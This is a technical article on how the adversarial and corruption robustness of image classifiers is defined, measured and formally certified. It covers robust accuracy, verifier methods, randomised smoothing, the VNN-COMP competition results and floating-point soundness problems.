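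Evaluators also disagree about how to count inputs that the model gets wrong before any change, such as A's first image. If that image counts as a failure, A's robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 is 3 out of 5, or 60%. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) leaves such images out, which would give A 3 out of 4, or 75%. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) presents Bastani's definition, which compares the model's answer on the changed image with its answer on the original, even if that original answer was wrong. Under this definition, if A gives the same wrong answer to its first image for every change up to 0.03, the image counts as robust and A scores 4 out of 5, or 80%.

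Measuring robustness only on correctly labelled images can favour the less accurate model. Suppose one model labels 60 of 100 images correctly and is robust on 54 of those, while another labels 90 correctly and is robust on 72 of those. The first scores 90% and the second 80%, although the second stays correct under every change up to ε on 18 more images.

### Reporting every radius

Bosman and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution of critical radii, which lets a reader look up robust accuracy at any ε. They tested the idea on 12 networks that other researchers had trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The networks' test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those the network labelled correctly.

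For each image, a complete verifier checked whether any change up to a given ε could cause an error. A search over values of ε between 0.001 and 0.399 narrowed the image's robustness radius to an interval 0.002 wide. On training images, this took about 12 checks and nearly two hours per image. In 2.6% of all cases, the verifier ran out of time or memory, which left a wider interval.

These networks reverse rank in the same way as A and B. At ε = 0.012, which many earlier studies had used, the network "net" had a robust accuracy of 100% on training images and "relu_4_1024" had 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. Someone who tested only at 0.012 would have recommended the network that does worse at 0.04.

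Networks also differ in which images are easy to disturb. Bosman and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 if the images have the same order of robustness for both networks and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For "net" and "relu_4_1024", the correlation was 0.18 on training images. The average over all pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. A test set chosen because its images are hard for one network may therefore be fairly easy for another.

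For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii form a bell curve. The researchers also found no significant difference between training and test images for any network. However, each sample had at most 100 images, so these tests could have missed moderate differences. If the log-normal pattern is real, evaluators could estimate a network's whole distribution of radii from fairly few images.

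The method worked much less well on larger networks and harder images. Bosman and colleagues tried it on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier could not complete any checks for 19% to 62% of the images. On the convolutional traffic-sign networks, at least 85% of the radii had unresolved checks between the largest change proved safe and the smallest known to cause an error. The researchers excluded both groups from further analysis.

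They also studied adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to mislead it. This increased the average critical radius in the simpler digit and traffic-sign networks, but one traffic-sign network's test accuracy fell from 79.4% to 58.6% after one form of the training. The distributions leave out mislabelled images, so they reflect the gain in robustness but not the loss in accuracy. The log-normal pattern also disappeared in most of the adversarially trained digit networks.

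A whole distribution is awkward to use as a pass mark, so Kielhöfer and colleagues reduce it to one number, the robustness margin. The evaluator chooses a tolerable share of failures σ, such as 5%, and reports the radius that the other 95% of correctly labelled inputs reach. This reverses the procedure for robust accuracy, in which the evaluator fixes the radius ε and measures a share. The researchers argue that practitioners already know how to set an acceptable failure rate, whereas choosing ε requires expertise in verification. However, practitioners still have to decide whether a margin of, say, 0.02 is enough.

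Kielhöfer and colleagues studied how many images the calculation needs, using three of the twelve digit networks. They drew samples of 10 to 850 radii, repeated each draw 1,000 times, and compared two ways of calculating a confidence interval. One method sorts the radii and picks two of them as the ends of the interval. With 100 images and σ = 5%, for example, a 95% interval runs from the 2nd smallest radius to the 11th smallest. The other method assumes a log-normal distribution.

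Sorting needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, while the log-normal method needed about 100. At two hours per image, the difference is about eight days of computing per network. With fewer than 20 images, sorting often ranked one of two equally robust networks above the other. This is expected, since a random sample of 10 images has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing none of the most fragile 5%.

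Bosman and colleagues had rejected the log-normal pattern for one of the three networks, yet the log-normal method still gave intervals consistent with the result from 850 images. That is encouraging, but three small networks are not much evidence. The choice of summary also affected how the networks compared. "Relu_4_1024" had the highest median radius of the 12 networks on training images, but at σ = 5% it was only level with "net".

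### Lipschitz constants and the CLEVER score

When a network is too large for an exact search, evaluators can estimate its critical radii from how steeply its scores change. Let g(x) be the lead of the correct label's score over a rival's. The local Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|g(x′) − g(x″)| ≤ L × ‖x′ − x″‖

for any two inputs x′ and x″ in a chosen region around the image. In other words, L is the fastest rate at which the lead can change there. If the lead is 3 and L is 100, the lead can't disappear until the change reaches 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03. The critical radius is therefore at least 0.03, provided the region extends that far. With several rival labels, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each and takes the smallest result.

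L is hard to find, so the CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, relies on an estimate. The program measures the slope at many random points near the image, then fits an extreme-value distribution to estimate the maximum slope, L. The score is the lead divided by this estimate.

A CLEVER score is an estimate, because the random sample it relies on can miss the steepest point. If the true L is 100 but the estimate from the sample is 60, the score is 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05, although the true critical radius might be as low as 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03. Bosman and colleagues describe CLEVER as a way to provide formal guarantees, but a guaranteed radius requires a proven upper limit on L, which some verifiers can compute.

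### Four logical definitions of robustness

An evaluator can also use the Lipschitz condition itself as the requirement. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) compare it with three other definitions of robustness that researchers use, often without saying which one they mean. Each definition sets a condition that must hold for every x′ within ε of the original input x. Here f(x) is the network's output.

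| Definition | Condition for every x′ within ε of x |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct label's probability is above a threshold η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖ |

The critical radius and robust accuracy both rest on classification robustness, since they depend only on whether the label is right.

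Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L × ε. If L is 10 and ε is 0.1, the output can move by at most 1. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to jump by the full δ after an arbitrarily small change in the input.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other label can then have a higher probability. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, because the correct label could have a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50.

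The two classification properties don't imply standard or Lipschitz robustness, and neither of those implies a classification property. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a blurry handwritten 7 to which a network gives a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers the probability to 49% and the label becomes 9, the network violates classification robustness, although its output has hardly changed. If the change instead raises the probability to 91%, the label stays correct, but the large jump violates standard robustness for any small δ. Standard robustness also doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the perturbation set satisfies it.

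Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs from GTSRB. For each dataset, they trained one network in the ordinary way and three others with an extra penalty for violating one of the definitions. They did not train a network directly for classification robustness, because picking the highest score is a discontinuous operation that gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. The strong version is the usual substitute. They then used Marabou, a neural-network verifier, to check each network on 200 test images with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The networks' scores could range from −100 to 100.

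| Extra training for | Classification robustness, clothing | Standard robustness, clothing | Classification robustness, signs | Standard robustness, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard robustness | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image, but training for it produced far more standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. Casadio and colleagues conclude that developers should train for a stronger property than the one they want to verify. Part of the gain may come from the settings, though. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz condition lets the output change by at most 1, while the standard condition allows 10, so the networks trained for Lipschitz robustness had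 a target at least ten times stricter.

Training for strong classification robustness hardly improved classification robustness, even though the first property implies the second. In experiments, this training also did not help against attacks on standard robustness.

The choice of definition can greatly change an evaluator's result. At the same ε, the clothing network trained for standard robustness was robust on 65.8% of images by the standard definition and on 2.0% by the classification definition. A change of 10 in each score is often enough to put a wrong label ahead, so an output can count as stable by the standard definition even when the label changes.

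Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification definitions because they can impose contradictory requirements. If a shirt and a coat in the data are 0.15 apart and ε is 0.1, some images lie within ε of both, and no classifier can label them both "shirt" and "coat". But they find Lipschitz robustness the hardest definition to interpret, since it is unclear what it means for label probabilities to move by at most twice the distance between two images. A pedestrian detector's label determines whether the car brakes, so classification robustness is still the natural requirement there, with ε kept small enough to avoid contradictions.

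All four definitions measure robustness around particular images. No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust at every input, because some inputs always lie next to a point where the label changes. Wang and colleagues describe a solution by Leino and colleagues, who let the classifier decline to answer near such points. Any two inputs within a set distance of each other must then receive the same label, unless the classifier declines to answer on at least one of them.

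### Attackers and bad weather

The right measure depends on what causes the change in the input. An attacker looks for the worst change in the perturbation set, while changes from rain or sensor noise are not chosen to cause errors. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which covers natural causes such as blur, snow and ageing hardware.

The two measures can give very different results. When Casadio and colleagues drew random changes from the perturbation set, standard robustness held in 100% of samples and strong classification robustness in more than 98%. Yet Marabou found classification robustness on at most 2% of images for the clothing and sign networks trained for its strong version. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because the networks that Marabou checked had only 30 neurons in their first layer, while those in the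 attack experiments had 100. Still, such a large gap suggests that a network can withstand nearly all random changes but fail under the worst one. The 2% would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger for a camera that faces only sensor noise, and the 98% would greatly understate it for a face-recognition gate that criminals want to fool.

For natural causes, evaluators often use benchmarks of artificially degraded images. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and image compression, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind c, the corruption error is

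CE(c) = sum of the model's error rates over the five levels ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same levels

The reference model is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 kinds of corruption, and a value below 100% means the model did better than AlexNet overall.

Dividing a model's error rates by those of a reference model stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a benchmark has only two kinds of corruption, and the reference model misclassifies 80% of foggy images and 50% of brightened ones. Model P misclassifies 60% and 20%, so its ratios are 0.75 and 0.40 and its mean corruption error is 57.5%. Model Q misclassifies 44% and 35%, so its ratios are 0.55 and 0.70 and its mean corruption error is 62.5%. P is better by this measure, but Q has the lower average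 error rate, at 39.5% against P's 40%.

A model can also achieve a low mean corruption error by being accurate on clean images, even if corruption harms it as much as it harms other models. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images. This is closer to a definition that Wang and colleagues quote from a review of machine-learning testing, in which robustness is the difference between correctness with and without a perturbation.

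Mean corruption error gives fog and image compression equal weight, but a car may encounter one much more often than the other. The measure therefore doesn't estimate how often the car's camera will fail. Estimating that would require the violation probability under the weather the car encounters.

### Do small pixel changes represent real hazards?

Some researchers object that the usual perturbation sets have little to do with the hazards a system faces. According to Wang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues argued that evaluators with limited resources should concentrate on the changes that matter in specific risk scenarios, and need not verify complete robustness to small pixel changes. Huang and colleagues studied rotation, scaling, cropping and tilting.

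Enlarging ε does not solve the problem. If a camera moves slightly, a white lane marking on dark asphalt may shift by one pixel. A person would hardly notice the shift, but pixels at the edge of the marking may jump from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of 0.8 in the maximum norm. An ε of 0.8 would include this change, but once ε reaches 0.5, the perturbation set of every image contains the same uniform grey picture, and no classifier could give that picture the right label for every original.

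The alternative is to define the perturbation set by a real-world transformation. If T(x, θ) is the image x rotated by θ degrees, the set can contain T(x, θ) for all angles up to 5° in either direction. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car photograph that the network must still label "car" after any such rotation. The critical radius is then the smallest rotation, in degrees, that causes an error. Researchers call such changes semantic perturbations because they alter a meaningful feature of the scene instead of individual pixels. Mohapatra and colleagues have verified networks against changes in brightness, contrast and rotation.

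An engineer can connect these limits to the hazard much more easily than limits on pixel changes. If the camera mount can tilt by at most 3°, then 3° is the natural limit, and a critical radius of 4° leaves 1° to spare. The mount's maximum tilt gives no obvious value for the largest allowed change in a pixel.

But the transformation has to resemble the hazard. Darkening every pixel by the same amount imitates a dim evening, but doesn't add the glare of headlights or a moving shadow. Fremont and colleagues traced some failures of the TaxiNet runway system to the aircraft's own shadow, and a test that only changed brightness uniformly would have missed those failures. Real conditions also occur together, so a network that withstands 3° of tilt and a 20% loss of brightness separately may fail when both happen at once. And a radius in degrees can't be combined with one in units of brightness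 without a conversion, which brings back the problem of mixed units in margins.

Pixel-based sets are still appropriate when an attacker can edit the digital image or when the hazard consists of small errors in many pixels.

### Choosing the norm and ε

For pixel-based sets, the norm should match the kind of change. The maximum norm suits small errors spread across the whole image, such as sensor noise or rounding. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so counting the changed pixels fits that case better than the maximum norm. The Euclidean norm limits the total change, whether it is spread out or concentrated in a few places. In practice, people often choose a norm because their tools support it. Kielhöfer and colleagues used the maximum norm because most verifiers support it, which makes results easier to obtain but doesn't show that the norm fits the hazard.

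Researchers often take their value of ε from earlier studies. Bosman and colleagues compared digit networks at ε = 0.012 because other studies had used that value, but they also trained digit networks against changes of up to 0.3, 25 times as large. Casadio and colleagues used 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps.

The data limit how large ε can be. If the two closest images with different labels are 0.3 apart in the maximum norm, ε must be below 0.15. Otherwise, their perturbation sets will overlap, and the requirement will assign two different labels to the same image.

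The hazard should determine the size of ε below that limit. Suppose a camera adds random noise to each brightness value independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one brightness step. In a colour image with 1.8 million brightness values, a few will usually be off by four or five steps. Setting ε at six steps, or about 0.024, covers all the noise in about 99.6% of images. But the perturbation set also contains carefully arranged patterns that random noise would almost never produce. A system required to reach 99% robust accuracy at ε = 0.024 would therefore need protection against an attacker, even though the engineer derived ε from harmless noise.

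## Proving a lower bound on robustness

A requirement such as 99% robust accuracy at ε = 0.024 covers far more images than anyone could test. If each of the 3,072 brightness values in a 32 × 32 colour image can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than 1,400 digits. Verifiers instead calculate limits on the network's output that hold for the whole perturbation set. If those limits rule out a wrong answer, the image's critical radius is greater than ε.

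Certified accuracy counts only the test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust. Suppose a network labels 92 of 100 images correctly. The verifier proves 60 of them robust, finds counterexamples for 20 and runs out of time on 12. The certified accuracy is 60%, while the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 72%. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network.

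### Interval bounds

The simplest way to calculate the limits is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

margin = h₂ − h₁ − 0.3

The margin is the correct label's score minus the rival label's score, so the network answers correctly as long as the margin is positive. For the original input, h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.8 and the margin is 0.3. At ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, each input coordinate can change by up to 0.1 in either direction.

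| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Margin | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The method computes a lower bound on the margin by subtracting the highest h₁ and 0.3 from the lowest h₂, which gives 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the network is robust. But no input produces a margin of −0.1, because the lowest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.4 and the highest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.6. Throughout this perturbation set x₁ is at least as large as x₂, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = 2x₂ − 0.3. Its true minimum is 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the network is robust.

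For a general ε, the interval bound on the margin is 0.3 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε. Intervals can therefore certify this input only up to ε = 0.075, half its critical radius of 0.15.

Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice, but the intervals tend to widen with every layer. Developers can compensate by training the network to keep them narrow, which usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

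### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Linear relaxation tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. At ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ never falls below zero, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂. If the verifier keeps this formula instead of the range 0 to 0.4, x₁ cancels out and the verifier computes the exact minimum, +0.1.

At larger values of ε, h₁ may be either switched on or stuck at zero, and no single linear formula describes it. At ε = 0.14, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.08 to 0.48. The verifier then uses a straight line that lies on or above max(0, x₁ − x₂) over that range:

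h₁ ≤ (6/7) × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.08)

Substituting the line for h₁ shows that the margin is at least approximately x₁/7 + 13x₂/7 − 0.369. This bound is smallest at x₁ = 0.36 and x₂ = 0.16, where it equals −0.02. The margin's true minimum is +0.02, so the property holds, but the relaxation narrowly fails to prove it. On this network, the relaxation succeeds up to ε = 0.133.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If h₁ is on, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.02. If h₁ is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.22. Both bounds are positive, so the verifier has proved robustness at ε = 0.14. It can do the same for every ε below the critical radius.

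| Method | Largest ε certified (limit) |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.075 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.133 |
| Branch and bound | 0.15 |

Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce more than a billion. Verifiers rarely need to examine them all, because a good bound often settles a large group of cases at once. But for common networks and properties the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

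Most of the research therefore goes into better bounds and fewer cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) uses linear constraints to remove parts of the input region already shown to be safe. On some control problems this more than halved the running time. A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs instead of the states of the units, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input aircraft collision-avoidance network. *(DNN)²* (Rosen, 2026) replaces the straight lines with a tighter relaxation that takes more computation, and its bounds often match the exact answer.

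No tool is best on every network. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, compares leading verifiers and finds that they complement one another. In one category of the 2022 competition, two competitive tools each solved many problems that the other did not. Two evaluators who test the same network on the same images at the same ε can report different certified accuracies if they use different verifiers, or the same verifier with different time limits. An evaluator with several tools can count an image as certified if any of them finds a proof, provided all the tools are sound.

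### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives robustness guarantees for large networks without analysing their layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The evaluator builds a new classifier around the original network. This classifier runs the network on many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most frequent label.

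If the network gives that label to noisy copies with probability at least p, and p is above 0.5, then the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

in the Euclidean norm. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is 1.16.

To see why, suppose the network gives the right label on one side of a flat boundary and the wrong label on the other. If 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary, the image must be 2.33 standard deviations from it, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image 1.16 towards the boundary raises the share of wrong answers to 50%, and any further movement changes the winning label. Cohen and colleagues proved that the flat boundary is the worst case, so if 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, the image must move at least 1.16 before the winning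 label changes, whatever the boundary's shape.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. The evaluator estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label. With a 0.1% chance of error, the evaluator can claim only that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises to 1.91. An evaluator who draws more samples can therefore report a larger radius for the same classifier. If the chance of error is 0.1% per image, a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates on average.

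The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The network might mislabel an unaltered image but label most noisy copies of it correctly. Its critical radius would then be zero, even though the smoothed classifier would have a certificate. A manufacturer relying on the guarantee therefore has to install the smoothed classifier in the car. If the camera takes 10 images per second and the classifier uses 1,000 noisy copies of each, the computer must run the network 10,000 times per second.

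Increasing σ enlarges the radius at a given p, but the added noise hides more of the picture, so developers usually train the network on noisy images and accept some loss of accuracy. The radius is also limited because it is measured in the Euclidean norm. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.16 covers a uniform change of only 0.003 in each brightness value, which is less than one brightness step.

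### Certified accuracies and network sizes

Certified accuracy varies greatly with the images, the norm and ε. The table combines published results for three standard image sets. ImageNet contains photographs of objects in 1,000 categories.

| Images | Norm and ε | Basis of the guarantee | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean, 0.3 | Lipschitz constant | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.141 | Lipschitz constant | about 47% |
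| CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 2/255 | Bounds with branch and bound | about 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | Bounds with branch and bound | about 35% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 0.5 | Randomised smoothing | 71% |

The Lipschitz figures follow from counts in Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). They include images that the network labels wrongly but consistently, so certified accuracy is somewhat lower. On MNIST it must be between 93.8% and 95.5%, because the network mislabels 1.67% of the test images. The two maximum-norm results come from De Palma and colleagues (2024), and the ImageNet result comes from Carlini and colleagues (2022).

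ImageNet is the hardest of the three sets to classify, yet its certified figure of 71% is twice the lowest CIFAR-10 figure of 35%, mainly because the ImageNet requirement is much weaker. Spread evenly over a photograph, a Euclidean change of 0.5 moves each brightness value by a third of a step. The CIFAR-10 requirement at 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps, which amounts to a Euclidean change of up to 1.74 in an image with far fewer pixels. The ImageNet guarantee is also statistical. Without these details, the two percentages could easily mislead a reader.

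Training a network for certifiable robustness also reduces its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The network De Palma and colleagues trained for perturbations of up to 8/255 correctly labels only about 53% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. A pedestrian detector that lost this much accuracy would fail its accuracy requirement regardless of its robustness.

The largest network a verifier can handle depends on the type of network and the property being verified. The largest in the annual competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers set by training. Its 18 test problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 brightness values. But the competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier that is harder to analyse, have at most 76,000 parameters. Their developers reduced the number of layers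 to make verification feasible, and the networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for neural-network verifiers at a few million neurons. Lipschitz methods can handle larger networks because they need only a short calculation per image, and Murray cites recent work that applied them to models with billions of parameters.

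Two competition benchmarks show how far this is from a working pedestrian detector. One uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, with a much smaller internal network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The verifier must show that at least one predicted box still identifies the object with enough confidence. The other, MetaRoom, covers camera movement inside a room. It turns each movement into a range of values for every pixel, and the verifier must determine whether the label stays the same. The camera might, for example, move 0.01 millimetres or rotate 0.00025°, whereas a camera mount that can tilt by 3° allows a rotation 12,000 times as large.

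### How the annual competition compares verifiers

The verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organisers used 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones.

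In 2026, a correct answer scored 10 points and a wrong one −150, so guessing "proved" raised a tool's expected score only if fewer than one in 16 such guesses were wrong. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gave a benchmark with 12 problems the same weight as one with 1,080.

The organisers published two rankings because the same counterexample sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware. One ranking accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they ran it again. The other allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

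| Tool | Problems solved (exact check) | Score, exact check | Score, with tolerance | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
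| nnenum | 1,596 | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swap places under the second rule, although neither tool changed. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted 19 NNV answers that had not previously counted as wrong. Counting solved problems would give a third ranking, with nnenum fifth and NNV last. NNV does better on score because every benchmark counts equally and it entered 15 of the 16 regular benchmarks, while nnenum entered 11.

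SobolBox is an example of why the penalty matters. It samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and returns "proved" if everything it found is safe. Its developer acknowledges that these results are unsound, since a violation could lie between the samples. Under the exact check, SobolBox returned "proved" 1,122 times, more often than PyRAT.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, which had also won every edition since 2021, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this approach. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks, including those for vision transformers and YOLO, which may give it some advantage in preparing for them.

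The share of competition problems that a tool solves is not a certified accuracy. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed the images for which an attack found an error and the images that a simple bound could certify. The remaining hard problems are useful for comparing tools, but the tools' success on them does not directly measure the networks' robustness.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 11 teams, 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. In the results presented on 24 July, Ladner and colleagues again placed α,β-CROWN first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. Vibecheck was new, and a team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The university's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that tries an attack and then linear relaxation without any branching,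 came ninth. Its developer intends it partly as a test of the benchmarks, because a benchmark that it can almost completely solve no longer separates good verifiers from average ones.

The competition also maintains pressure for a common format for writing properties. A file in the VNN-LIB format describes what would count as a counterexample, and the verifier must find one or prove that none exists. Version 1.0 had no properly defined syntax, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different files. Version 1.0 also couldn't express a property that relates the network's output to its input, so the proposers of one benchmark, based on an aircraft taxiing network, had to add a connection that copied the inputs to the output.

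Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 in December 2025 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list. It has a formal grammar and can describe several networks, or several runs of one network, in a single property. Engineers need this to check monotonicity, for example, which means comparing two runs to see whether the larger input gives the larger output. All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came with a version 2.0 file. A shared format ensures that two tools work on the same property, but it doesn't help anyone choose the norm or ε.

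### Problems with known answers

For most competition problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the rules require the second to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns the same 10 points as a real one, so the 2025 counts of wrong answers are minimums.

Some benchmarks avoid this by construction. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known solutions into networks, half with a counterexample and half without. Every problem in SoundnessBench contains a counterexample that is hard for standard attacks to find, so a tool that reports a proof there almost certainly has a bug. Because SoundnessBench contains no true properties, it can't be used to test how well a verifier proves them.

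*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStressGT, a program that generates the missing kind of problem, one that is robust by mathematical construction. The tester can make these problems harder without changing the answer. One method calculates the exact critical radius of a small network, then sets ε just below it. A verifier with loose bounds will fail to prove robustness, as linear relaxation did at ε = 0.14 in the two-input example.

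Another method exploits verifiers that treat units separately. Let one unit compute max(0, x + 0.2) and another max(0, −x + 0.2), with x between −1 and 1, and let the correct label's score be the larger of the two. Each unit can be zero, so an interval method gives a lower bound of zero and cannot show that the score is positive. But the units are never both zero, because the larger is always |x| + 0.2, so the score is at least 0.2. VeriStressGT combines many such pairs, and a verifier that splits them one at a time soon has a huge number of cases to check.

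Another method tests how well verifiers handle large networks. The first part of the network gives the same output for every image in the perturbation set, so any layers after it do too. The tester can therefore attach a network of any depth and width, and the correct answer is still "robust".

Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on their test problems and found several numerical-tolerance issues and a programming bug in popular tools. They also estimate what makes each problem hard, such as loose relaxations or a complicated boundary between labels, so that developers can tell why a tool failed. Success on these problems is evidence that a verifier works correctly, and failure shows a weakness. But because the networks are artificial, developers can't use either result to predict how often the verifier will succeed on a trained pedestrian detector.

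### Proofs over real numbers and rounded arithmetic

Even a correct proof may not apply to the program in the car, because that program computes with rounded numbers. Computers usually store each value in 32-bit floating point, a format that keeps about seven significant digits, and they round the result of every operation.

Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function some networks use in their units, which divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would be wrong for the running program. The sums (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can also round differently, so the same network may give different outputs on two processors that add numbers in different orders.

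One response is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test problems, from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight established software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong answer for 3%. Most could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

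Murray studied how much rounding matters in practice, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. It certifies an image if the correct label's lead exceeds L × ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant. The certifier's code is formally verified and uses exact arithmetic, but it assumes the network's arithmetic is also exact. Because L overestimates the network's sensitivity, the certificates might have enough slack to absorb rounding.

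Murray found false certificates for all three networks he tested, on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. These occurred at ε between roughly 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which is far too small to matter. At the usual values of ε, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search of ordinary test images found no false certificates on the networks as trained.

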